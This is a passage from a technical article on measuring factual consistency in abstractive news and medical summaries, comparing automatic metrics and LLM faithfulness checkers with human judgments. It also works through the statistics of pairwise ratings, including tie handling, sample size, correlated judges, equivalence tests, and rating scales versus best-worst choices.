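- For recall, the questions come from the article and the second model looks for answers in the summary. Here the program records only how likely the summary is to contain an answer, right or wrong. Questions about important content count for more.

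The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either half is low.

In the paper's example, a guard slips during a ceremony at Buckingham Palace, but a faulty summary places the ceremony at St James's Palace. The recall half does not penalise the error, since the summary does name a place. The precision half penalises it only partly: the two answers share the word "Palace", so the wrong one still scores 0.4 out of 1.

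Precision corresponds to faithfulness and recall to informativeness, so the combined score mixes the two questions that annotators answer separately. The Harlow Bridge story shows how much this can matter. Suppose the article yields eight equally important questions, with the answers Harlow Bridge, 3 June, inspectors, cracks, April, eight weeks, £400,000 and Milford. The baseline summary yields four (Harlow Bridge, six weeks, inspectors, cracks), Rival A yields six (Harlow Bridge, 3 June, six weeks, £400,000, a lorry, Milford) and Rival B yields one (Harlow Bridge). "Six weeks" gets half marks against "eight weeks", and the lorry gets none.

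| Summary | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A (wrong length, invented lorry) | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Baseline (wrong length) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Rival B (no errors) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

An annotator would rank the three in the opposite order for faithfulness.

Real summaries differ less in length than these, and the combined score does follow human ratings to some extent. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, its correlation with experts' ratings of factual consistency was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the precision half alone. On XSum, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.33. Scialom and colleagues kept the recall half because they also wanted to predict how relevant a summary's content is, which the combined score did much better than precision alone (0.39 against 0.22). Cao and Wang used the combined score as their main measure of factual consistency.

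### FactCC: a classifier trained on altered sentences

FactCC takes an article and a summary sentence and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent with the article. Training it required a large number of labelled examples, which did not exist in 2019, so *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* generated them from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles. Translating a sentence into another language and back gave a reworded version that was still true, while negating it or swapping a name, number or pronoun gave a false one. The resulting dataset had about a million examples, half of them false.

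They then labelled 503 sentences from real summaries by hand. FactCC classified 74% of these correctly, with the two classes weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. The same kind of model trained on existing data on whether one sentence follows from another scored 52%. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved summaries that violated common sense. People notice these errors easily, but they are hard to create by swapping words.

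The swapped names and numbers all came from the same article, so FactCC's training data covered misplaced facts, not invented ones like the lorry. The developers also assumed that summaries stay close to the article's wording. As a result, FactCC misclassifies highly reworded summaries, which *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) lists as a limitation. FactCC suits XSum badly because XSum summaries are heavily reworded and, in Cao and Wang's error study, more than half of BART's contained something invented.

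### ROUGE: words shared with a reference

Since ROUGE only counts words shared with a reference, one wrong word can make a summary false without lowering its score much. Suppose the reference is "Harlow Bridge will close to cars for eight weeks". A summary that changes "eight" to "six" still shares eight of the nine words, while the correct summary "Motorists cannot use Harlow Bridge for eight weeks" shares only five.

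In the tests by Scialom and colleagues, the simplest version of ROUGE correlated at 0.11 with the experts' consistency ratings. The correlation rose to 0.18 with eleven references per article, but most datasets have only one. Cao and Wang used ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

### The BART systems on XSum

The table sorts the systems by the judges' net win rate on factual consistency. The baseline's net win rate is zero by definition. Higher values are better in every column.

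| System on XSum | Judges | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, low-confidence | +24.3 | 33.35 | 25.47 | 36.19 |
| Entailment reranking | +19.0 | 32.95 | 38.45 | 36.55 |
| Unlikelihood training | +14.6 | 33.21 | 24.22 | 33.89 |
| Contrastive, batch | +11.4 | 33.18 | 24.88 | 36.76 |
| Baseline | 0 | 33.09 | 23.92 | 37.14 |

ROUGE-L ranks the baseline first, although the judges preferred the other four systems to it. It orders eight of the ten pairs of systems differently from the judges.

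QuestEval ranks the systems in the same order as the judges, except that it puts entailment reranking last, below the baseline, whereas the judges put it second. Entailment reranking scores only 0.14 points below the baseline, and all five systems are within 0.4 points of one another, so the QuestEval scores show effectively no difference where the judges found a clear one. The metrics also seem to cover the whole test set of about 11,000 articles, while the judges read 100, and differences this small could depend on the choice of articles.

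The recall half cannot be the whole explanation. Reranking made summaries less informative, but the batch variant did slightly worse on informativeness and still scored above the baseline on QuestEval.

One of the paper's sample articles, a football report, shows how reranking can improve a summary. Gateshead and Guiseley drew 1–1. Before the match, Gateshead were unbeaten in nine league games and Guiseley in five. The baseline summary described these runs as "unbeaten starts to the season", which the article doesn't support. The reranked summary gave only the 1–1 result. With unlikelihood training, the summary contained a new error, describing the draw as goalless.

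FactCC makes the opposite error about reranking. It gives reranking a lead of 14.5 points over the baseline, while no other system leads by more than 1.6. This lead is circular because reranking picks whichever draft FactCC scores highest. BART kept six drafts of each XSum summary. A classifier that approved 24% of summaries at random, judging each draft independently, would approve at least one of six drafts 81% of the time (1 − 0.76⁶). Picking an approved draft whenever there was one would therefore appear to raise a system's score from 24% to 81%. Real drafts resemble one another and FactCC is better than random, but using FactCC to select the drafts still inflates their FactCC score.

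Cao and Wang got the same result with PEGASUS, the other summariser in their error study. Reranking raised its FactCC score on XSum from 25.5 to 41.9, while QuestEval fell slightly. Human judges found that selecting by FactCC did make the BART summaries more factual, but the FactCC score can't be used to measure the improvement because it was also used to select the summaries. A developer who uses a metric to build a system therefore needs a different one to evaluate it.

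### The BART systems on CNN/DailyMail

| System on CNN/DailyMail | Judges | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, batch | +18.4 | 50.99 | 52.18 | 40.98 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence | +17.7 | 51.05 | 50.05 | 41.01 |
| Unlikelihood training | +14.3 | 51.01 | 48.57 | 41.23 |
| Entailment reranking | +4.0 | 51.02 | 49.84 | 40.89 |
| Baseline | 0 | 50.94 | 49.07 | 40.82 |

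All five QuestEval scores fall within 0.11 points, too little to distinguish the systems. FactCC ranks unlikelihood training below the baseline, although the judges rated it better in 52 comparisons and worse in only 9. Reranking gains less than a point on FactCC here, which fits with the judges rating 94.7% of its summaries as tied with the baseline.

On this dataset, ROUGE-L orders three of the ten system pairs differently from the judges, compared with four for QuestEval. This is a poor reason to trust ROUGE-L, since it got eight pairs wrong on XSum. With five systems and gaps this small, a metric can match or contradict the judges' ranking by chance.

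The 600 summaries from the error study, with their errors already marked, allow a larger test of the metrics. Cao and Wang correlated each metric with the percentage of a summary's words that belonged to an error. A good metric should correlate strongly and negatively with this percentage.

| Metric | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| FactCC | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.13 | −0.06 |

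QuestEval is clearly the best of the three, but its correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between summaries (0.43² is 0.18). FactCC's score on XSum is almost unrelated to the share of wrong words, as expected from its training data. Its correlation with the raw number of errors was slightly stronger, at −0.15.

### Medical reviews: five raters and six systems

News summaries are short, and a metric might do better on other material. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Cochrane reviews, which pool the results of many medical studies. The systems had to write each review's conclusion from the abstracts of its studies. Five of the six systems came from entrants to a 2022 competition, and the sixth was a BART baseline.

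Five raters familiar with biomedical language processing saw the real conclusion and two systems' versions of it. They chose the version that reflected the real one more accurately, or "Neither". The published data contain 452 choices, about 100 from each of four raters and about 50 from the fifth. A system got one point each time a rater chose its version, and "Neither" earned no points for either system. Wang and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each rater, then combined the five rankings with a Borda count, in which the top-ranked of the six systems gets five points from each rater, the second gets four, and so on.

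| System | Raters | ROUGE | BERTScore | PIO-Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| BART (baseline) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| SciSpace | 6 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

BERTScore, which works like ROUGE but matches words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling, ranked the raters' last choice first. Based on the ranks in the table, the correlation with the raters is 0.03 for ROUGE and −0.20 for BERTScore. Both metrics and the raters compared each summary with the real conclusion. This gave ROUGE an advantage that it lacks when annotators check a summary against its source.

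Stock phrases may partly explain this. The words "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" appeared in 65% of ITTC-2's summaries and 56% of SciSpace's, and these two systems had the best ROUGE ranks. The phrase appeared in only 19% of the summaries from ITTC-1, the raters' favourite. Such a phrase can match many references word for word without specifying which treatment lacks evidence, or for whom. However, the baseline also relied on a stock phrase and ranked last on ROUGE, so repetition alone does not produce a high rank.

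PIO-Overlap, which Wang and colleagues designed for the task, counts how many of the patients, treatments and outcomes named in the real conclusion are also named in the summary. Its rank correlation with the raters was 0.49, the highest of the metrics tested. When two other annotators separately assessed whether each summary had the right patients, treatment and outcome, PIO-Overlap's ranking nearly matched theirs, while ROUGE's ranking had a correlation of −0.66 with theirs.

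The raters' ranking is uncertain. Wang and colleagues resampled each rater's choices 10,000 times, and the new combined rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original. Individual raters also seemed to care about different qualities. The study therefore cannot establish that ITTC-1 is better than ITTC-2. It also did not test QuestEval or FactCC. It does establish fairly well that ranking these systems by ROUGE or BERTScore cannot replace human evaluation.

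### Faithfulness checkers in 2025 and 2026

Like FactCC, most of the newer programs read a document and a claim and decide whether the document supports the claim. Researchers compare them on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced with ten datasets and that now has eleven. Two contain news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and two contain summaries of dialogues. The rest contain mostly answers to questions, along with sentences from Wikipedia. People have labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. As LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains, the benchmark tests whether the given document supports the claim, so unlike CLIFF, it makes no exception for facts that Wikipedia confirms.

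The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of supported claims that the checker accepts and the percentage of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Checker | Year of score | All datasets | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 2024 | 66.5 | 54.3 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 76.5 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 74.7 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
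| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 |

The 2024 averages cover ten datasets and the 2026 averages eleven. QAFactEval, which like QuestEval relies on questions and answers, was barely better than guessing on CNN/DailyMail. Checkers have also become much smaller. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a score of 78.1 for a model with one-seventh as many parameters as the 2024 leader, which scored 77.4. The smaller model is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, and it scored only 57.5 without that training.

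The top two scores date from November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a system that splits a claim into parts, checks each part with up to three models from different companies, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The company they founded sells it. Its score of 79.51 is level with nimble-v4-max's 79.45, because the margin of error is about one point either way. Its lead on CNN/DailyMail is larger but rests on only 57 unsupported summaries, and the 95% interval runs from 69.8 to 83.0. On XSum, the best of the leading systems in 2026 is only about two points ahead of GPT-4 in 2024. Mistakes in the human labels may lower all these scores.

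A balanced accuracy in the high seventies does not reveal how well a checker would estimate a summariser's error rate. GauntletScore has similar scores on the two news datasets but makes different mistakes:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | True share unsupported | Share it flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 95.0% | 57.9% | 10% | 10% |
| XSum | 64.9% | 85.0% | 49% | 59% |

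On CNN/DailyMail, the system flags about the right number of summaries only because it misses 24 bad ones and wrongly flags 25 good ones. On XSum, it rejects about a third of the good summaries and overstates the error rate by ten percentage points.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found the same problem across five checkers. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly equal balanced accuracy, but on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either were flagged by both. When the checkers were used to compare systems, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of pairs wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 20%, either by reporting a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. No checker rated a significantly worse system as significantly better. That is reassuring for large improvements, but a developer testing a small change could easily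 see a false difference or miss a real gain.

Like ROUGE, these checkers favour summaries that copy the document's wording. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their word pairs also appeared in the document. When a summary copied most of its wording, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims. When a supported claim was heavily reworded, they were more likely to reject it. This matches GauntletScore's results on the two news datasets, and it means a summariser could improve its score by copying more.

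The benchmark also measures something different from a better, tie or worse comparison. For CNN/DailyMail, it treats the whole summary as one claim, so a summary with one wrong detail and a summary with five both count as unsupported. Even a perfect checker used this way would mark both the baseline and Rival A as unsupported on the bridge story, because both get the length of the repairs wrong. An annotator comparing the two would mark Rival A as worse because of the lorry.

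## Counting ties and choosing the number of judgments

Small differences between systems are hard to detect with human judgments as well as with automatic checkers. In the head-masking study, Cao and Wang collected 150 ratings of faithfulness and got 15 wins, 11 losses and 124 ties. A developer could read this as a slight gain, as no difference, or as too little data to tell. The right reading depends on how one counts the ties and how many judgments it takes to detect a difference of that size.

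### How often two systems are nearly equal

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined how close the results are in four collections of human preferences. Lee measures the gap between two systems by the margin, the winner's share of the decisive judgments minus one half. Fifteen wins out of 26 is a share of 0.577, so the margin is 0.077. A margin of 0.10 corresponds to a 60–40 split.

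| Dataset | What people compared | Comparisons | Margin of 0.10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Two chatbots' answers to a visitor's own question | 34 pairs of models | 18% (6) |
| MT-Bench | Two chatbots' answers to a fixed set of questions | 15 pairs of models | 20% (3) |
| Pick-a-Pic | Two images generated from the same description | 5,016 pairs of models on one description | 14% (710) |
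| BigCodeArena | Two programs, which the judge could run | 66 pairs of models | 41% (27) |

None of these people judged summaries. The last two rows are also less reliable than they look, because Lee required at least 200 decisive judgments per pair for Chatbot Arena but only 10 for Pick-a-Pic and BigCodeArena. With 10 judgments, a pair whose true split is 70–30 has about a one-in-three chance of getting a result between 4–6 and 6–4, which would count as nearly equal.

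Lee found that ties are more common between closely matched systems. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the 34 Chatbot Arena pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of 0.10 or less, although that group contains only six pairs.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found almost no such pattern in 106,000 votes from the same website. Ties were about as common between models with similar ratings as between models with quite different ones, and became slightly rarer only where the gap was widest. The question mattered more. GPT-4.1 graded the questions from 3,000 of the votes for difficulty and objectivity, and ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones.

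The two findings may be compatible. In half of Lee's pairs, the better model won at least 82% of decisive votes, and pairs that lopsided should produce fewer ties. The datasets also seem to differ in their content or in what they count as a tie, since 30–40% of the votes that Tang, Zhang and colleagues studied were ties. For summaries, both explanations are plausible. Two unequal systems will tie on an article too simple for either to get wrong, and a system that rarely changes the baseline's output will tie with it almost everywhere. A high tie rate alone therefore doesn't show that two systems are equally good.

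### Four ways to count a tie

The informativeness result from the head-masking study (54 wins, 29 losses and 67 ties) shows what each choice does.

The most common choice is to drop the ties and run a sign test on the rest. If neither system is better, each decisive judgment is like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that such a coin gives a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

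p = 2 × P(B ≥ the larger of wins and losses)

where B is the number of heads in as many tosses as there are decisive judgments. For 54 against 29, p is about 0.008. The number of ties does not enter the formula. Dey, Manjourides and Randles (2019), in *On Zeroes in Sign and Signed Rank Tests*, illustrate this with a drug trial in which 15 patients' heart rates rose and 3 fell. The p-value is 0.0075 whether 2 other patients showed no change or 12 did.

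A tie can also count as half a win for each system. The masked summaries then score 54 + 33.5 = 87.5 out of 150, or 58.3%, and the margin shrinks from 0.151 to 0.083. The new margin is exactly half the net win rate of 16.7 points, so reporting net win rates already treats ties this way.

Treating that score of 87.5 out of 150 as the result of 150 coin tosses wrongly raises p to about 0.04. A tie always contributes half a point, whereas a coin toss contributes 0 or 1, so the score varies less than the total of 150 tosses would. With the correct spread, the test statistic is (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses), the same as for the sign test without ties, and p is again about 0.008. Counting ties as half-wins therefore makes the reported difference smaller but does not weaken the evidence for it.

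The way ties are counted can still change which system looks best. In the CLIFF experiment on CNN/DailyMail, judges preferred entailment reranking to the baseline on factual consistency 14 times and the baseline twice. For unlikelihood training, the count was 52 to 9. If ties are excluded, reranking leads by 87.5% to 85.2% of decisive judgments. If each tie counts as half a win, unlikelihood training leads by 57.2% to 52.0%, because it improved far more summaries. A developer choosing between the two would surely want the comparison that includes ties.

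A stricter choice is to count ties against the new system. The masked summaries then win 54 of 150, or 36%, and the result no longer favours them. Dey and colleagues defend this as the right test for a different question: whether the new system wins more than half of all comparisons. Hardly any change to a summariser would pass this test. None of the four CLIFF systems came close to passing on either question.

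| Treatment of the 67 ties | Score of the masked summaries | Margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 54 of 83 (65.1%) | 0.151 | 0.008 |
| Half a win each | 87.5 of 150 (58.3%) | 0.083 | 0.008 (0.04 if treated as coin tosses) |
| Count them against the new system | 54 of 150 (36.0%) | −0.140 | No evidence of a gain |

The remaining option is to model the ties. Edwards (2025), in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, sets out the formula that Davidson proposed in 1970. Each system i has a strength πᵢ, and one further number, ν, governs how common ties are:

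P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

P(i and j tie) = ν√(πᵢπⱼ) / (πᵢ + πⱼ + ν√(πᵢπⱼ))

If ν is 0, there are no ties and the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. For the faithfulness result of 15 wins, 11 losses and 124 ties, the best-fitting strengths have a ratio of 15/11, or 1.36, and ν is 124/√(15 × 11), or 9.65.

That ratio would still be 1.36 if there were no ties, and Edwards, following an earlier objection by the statistician Herbert David, regards this as a flaw. If two chess players draw most of their games, we would normally conclude that they are close in strength. Edwards prefers to estimate the strengths first and the tendency to draw afterwards, which is consistent with counting draws as half-wins. Counting ties this way in the faithfulness result gives a ratio of 77 to 73, or 1.05.

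Researchers disagree about counting a tie as half a win. *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010) calls this a "crude" approximation, and *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) prefers models with an explicit term for ties. But Davidson's formula, which has such a term, assumes that for any given ν, ties are most likely between equally strong systems. This assumption fits Lee's data better than the votes that Tang, Zhang and colleagues analysed. A study with a single baseline gains little from a more complex model, and reporting the raw counts of wins, ties and losses lets readers treat ties however they prefer.

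### The sample size rule

Suppose a new system's true margin is d. How many decisive judgments does a study need to detect it?

If the systems are equal, the observed win share over n decisive judgments varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when the share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 0.5. If the new system is better, its observed share varies around 0.5 + d with nearly the same standard deviation. To cross the threshold 90% of the time, it needs to sit another 1.28 standard deviations beyond it. So

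d = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

and solving for n gives

n = 3.24² / (4d²) ≈ 2.63 / d²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments needed. Lee presents the rule in this form, but the method is much older. The version in *signtest*, a function in the statistics language R, comes from a 1987 paper by Noether, according to the function's documentation.

The rule counts only decisive judgments, so a planner has to divide its result by the expected share of decisive judgments to get the total number needed. Hoover points out in *Extending Power and Sample Size Approaches Developed for McNemar's Procedure* that standard software often lacks this step. The last two columns below use the tie rates from the head-masking study, and their figures are rounded to the nearest ten ratings.

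| True split | Decisive judgments | Ratings at 44.7% ties (informativeness) | Ratings at 82.7% ties (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 1,052 | 1,900 | 6,070 |
| 60–40 | 263 | 480 | 1,520 |
| 65–35 | 117 | 210 | 670 |
| 70–30 | 66 | 120 | 380 |

For the observed faithfulness margin of 0.077, the rule gives 2.63/0.077², or roughly 440 decisive judgments. Only 26 of the 150 ratings were decisive, so collecting 440 would take about 2,600 ratings. With 26 decisive judgments, a sign test is significant only if the split is at least 19 to 7. If the true split was the observed one, the study had less than a one-in-ten chance of getting a significant result.

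Lee's appendix makes ties appear to increase the number of ratings needed even more. At the low end of the Chatbot Arena margins, Lee reports 0.133 with ties dropped, 0.105 with half-wins and 0.093 with ties counted against one model, and concludes that dropping ties makes differences look easier to detect. This comparison ignores how many ratings it took to get the decisive ones. But putting a half-win margin into the rule repeats the coin-toss mistake. For informativeness in the head-masking study, this gives 379 ratings, when the correct figure is 116 decisive judgments, or 210 ratings. Lee's numbers are also inconsistent. The main results give 0.082 for the margin with ties dropped, and the appendix's required sample sizes are about a quarter larger than the rule gives.

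To find d, Lee recommends a pilot study of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 decisive judgments, so d is 0.06 and the full study needs 731. But a pilot that small estimates d too imprecisely. The 95% interval around 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true margin could be zero, or large enough for 66 judgments to suffice. The 15-to-11 result is also imprecise, so 440 is best read as an illustration of scale. It seems safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 60–40, and plan for that. A pilot is more useful for estimating the tie rate, provided it uses the same kind of judge as the full study, since LLM judges and people may declare ties at different rates.

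*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how computational linguistics papers evaluate long generated texts, found none that used a power calculation to choose its sample size. The median sample was 170 items. With one judgment per item and no ties, a study of that size can reliably detect a split of about 62–38. If 80% of the judgments are ties, the split among the other 34 has to be 78–22.

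Developers can save money by counting identical summaries as ties without asking annotators to judge them. Choosing articles on which systems tend to differ might also help, but the evidence is mixed. Lee argues that MT-Bench's fixed questions produce larger margins than Chatbot Arena's open-ended ones, yet the median margin in Lee's own results is smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Chatbot Arena (0.321).

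### Three ratings of one article

The calculations so far treat all 150 ratings as independent, but the ratings come from 50 articles, each with three judges. If masking makes BART leave a key date out of one summary, all three judges see the same omission, so their three votes against it provide less evidence than votes on three different articles would.

The standard correction uses the correlation ρ between two judges' verdicts on the same pair of summaries. With m judges per pair, n ratings are worth

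n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0, three ratings count as three. If ρ is 1, they count as one. Krippendorff's alpha with squared distances is close to this correlation, so the published alphas give a rough value for ρ, although Cao and Wang do not say which distance they used. On faithfulness, alpha was 0.47, and the 150 ratings are worth about 150/1.94, or 77. On informativeness, it was 0.30, and they are worth about 94.

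Agreement therefore has a cost. The more closely judges agree, the more their ratings can be trusted, but the less each extra judge adds. Applied to the sign test, the correction divides the test statistic by the square root of 1 + 2ρ:

| Comparison with the baseline | Wins–losses | p if independent | p corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head masking, informativeness | 54–29 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Head masking, faithfulness | 15–11 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
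| CLIFF on XSum, reranking, informativeness | 10–37 | < 0.001 | 0.003 |
| CLIFF on XSum, low-confidence, informativeness | 26–39 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| CLIFF on XSum, batch, factual consistency | 65–31 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| CLIFF on XSum, low-confidence, factual consistency | 94–21 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

The low-confidence system's factual gain is far too large for the correction to matter. The informativeness gain from head masking looked secure before the correction but is borderline after it.

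Lee tested for correlation of this kind in Chatbot Arena and found practically none. But more than 99.9% of the questions there appeared only once for a given pair of models, so there were almost no repeated ratings to correlate. The finding therefore does not apply to a summarisation study with three judges per article.

According to the formula, a fixed number of ratings gives more statistical power when spread over more articles than when several judges rate each article. Detecting the 15-to-11 difference would take about 2,600 articles with one rating each, or about 1,660 articles with three each, which is nearly 5,000 ratings. Since every judge has to read the article, the second plan takes almost twice as much work. But single ratings leave no way to measure agreement, so a sensible compromise is to have several judges rate a subset of the articles and one judge rate each of the rest.

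Ratings from the same judge are also related. Someone who is lenient about small errors will be lenient on all 50 articles, and adding articles does not average this out. In Lee's appendix, detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent judgments. If an influence shared by every judgment makes each pair correlate at just 0.001, even an unlimited number of judgments gives no more information than 1,000 independent ones, so the study can't reach its target. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that researchers overstate statistical power when they ignore that the same people rate many items. It recommends more annotators per item, which seems to contradict the advice to spread ratings over more articles, but the article-level formula ignores differences between judges. With only three judges, a significant result mainly shows what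 those three people prefer.

Some researchers avoid the repeated-ratings problem by reducing each item to one verdict. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), three annotators compared each pair of outputs and the majority decided. However, a majority vote discards a lone "better" when the other two judges say "tie". This could lose much of the evidence about informativeness, where judges often did not match one another's "better" or "worse" verdicts. Averaging the three verdicts for each article (+1 for better, 0 for a tie, −1 for worse) and testing the 50 averages keeps that information.

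### When the tie is the finding

Dey and colleagues report that statisticians with practical experience often object to treating ties as an obstacle to finding a winner, as everything above does, because "no change" is a meaningful response and in most settings should count in favour of the hypothesis of no difference. They suggest that researchers first decide what they want to know. Ties are irrelevant if the question is which direction of change is more common, but they belong in the analysis if the question is what typically happens.

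The objection is strong for head masking, where a developer would mainly want to know that faithfulness had not suffered. The 124 ties are the best evidence on that point, but the sign test discards them. Its p-value of 0.56 cannot support a claim of equality. Lee stresses that failing to detect a difference does not establish equivalence, since a study with four judgments would fail to detect almost any difference.

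A test of equivalence presumes that the systems differ until the data show otherwise. The researcher decides in advance the largest net win rate, in either direction, that would be too small to matter. The systems count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the net win rate falls within those limits, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For faithfulness under head masking, the net win rate was +2.7 points, with an interval from about −5 to +10 after correcting for repeated ratings. The study therefore narrowly fails to show equivalence within 10 points. But it gives reasonable evidence against a net loss of more than about 5 points, which is probably what the developer cared about.

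Ties reduce the number of judgments this kind of test needs, because the net win rate varies less when most verdicts are ties. If the systems really are equal, a study at this tie rate needs about 750 independent judgments, or about 1,460 ratings with three judges per article, to have a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. If the judges never declared a tie, it would need about 4,300 independent judgments.

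An equivalence test is easiest to pass with inattentive judges, because people who skim both summaries will call nearly everything a tie. A claim of equivalence therefore needs evidence that the judges would have noticed a difference, such as the share of planted errors they caught. The claim also concerns only how the systems compare, so both could be making the same errors.

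## Rating scales and best-worst choices compared among crowd workers

The number of judgments a study needs also depends on whether the format captures the differences annotators see. Tang and colleagues tested this for factual consistency in 2021 by comparing a 5-point Likert scale with best-worst scaling on summaries generated by BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM.

The researchers drew 100 articles each from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, leaving out any for which two systems had produced the same summary. Each block of work contained five articles with four summaries each, and was completed by three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Workers earned $5 for about 20 minutes, or about four minutes to read each article and judge its summaries. To qualify, the 350 workers needed at least 500 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, and had to live in one of five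 English-speaking countries.

Tang and colleagues also tried a variant of each format: a 10-point rating scale and a weighted form of best-worst scaling. In the weighted form, workers also rated from 1 to 3 how far apart the best and worst summaries were, and this rating was used to calculate the systems' scores.

| Format | CNN/DailyMail: alpha | CNN/DailyMail: split-half | XSum: alpha | XSum: split-half |
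|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-point scale | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| 10-point scale | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Weighted best-worst | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling gave far more stable system scores than the 5-point scale. On XSum, the 5-point scale was slightly more stable.

### Ratings that bunch

Tang and colleagues think the reason is that CNN/DailyMail summaries contain few factual errors. Workers gave many of them a 4 or a 5, so the systems' averages were close together. With best-worst scaling, a worker who would have given two summaries a 5 still has to choose between them. XSum summaries vary more in quality, so their ratings spread out without forced choices.

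The averages fit this account. The scales of the two formats differ, so only the gaps within a column matter.

| System | CNN/DailyMail: 5-point | CNN/DailyMail: best-worst | XSum: 5-point | XSum: best-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.02 | 3.59 | 3.43 | 3.57 |
| PEGASUS | 3.89 | 3.23 | 3.35 | 3.25 |
| ProphetNet | 3.86 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.36 |
| BERTSUM | 3.86 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

On CNN/DailyMail, BART leads PEGASUS by about 0.13 standard deviations in the ratings and 0.32 in the best-worst scores. The lead in the ratings looks a little smaller than it should because their standard deviation also includes differences in how lenient workers were. Even so, best-worst scaling seems to have revealed a difference that was barely visible in the ratings.

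Two results fit the explanation less well. If a lack of room on the scale caused the bunching, ten steps should have helped a lot, but they raised split-half reliability on CNN/DailyMail only from 0.46 to 0.51. Steen and Markert also found that forced rankings were less reliable than ratings for repetitiveness, even though the summaries were similar in quality there too. This is possibly because two summaries without any repetition are equal, which leaves no difference for a forced choice to reveal, whereas two mostly accurate summaries may still differ in some detail.

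Ratings bunched even more in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, May 2026). BART generated several drafts of each summary, and the paper's method picks the draft that agrees best with a second set of drafts. Two of the method's three versions also use a score from a program, FENICE or FIZZ, for how well the article supports the draft. For each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, three Mechanical Turk workers rated five summaries from 1 to 5.

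| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| New method, with FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 |
| Baseline (ordinary BART) | 4.79 | 4.19 |
| New method, with FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 |
| New method, agreement between drafts only | 4.74 | 4.31 |
| Human-written reference | 4.57 | 3.32 |

The four BART systems score near the top of the factuality scale, within 0.13 points of one another. The best version of the new method leads the baseline by 0.08 points. With 150 ratings per system, 12 ratings of 5 instead of 4 would produce that lead. The paper concludes that annotators consistently preferred the new method's summaries, but two of the method's three versions scored below the baseline on factuality.

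The same workers also ranked the five summaries from best to worst, with ties allowed. The FENICE and agreement-only versions had the best average ranks, the baseline and the FIZZ version ranked about the same, and the human-written reference came last. This order resembles the informativeness ratings more than the factuality ratings. Workers ranked overall quality, so the ranking can't show whether comparing the summaries on factuality would have separated the systems.

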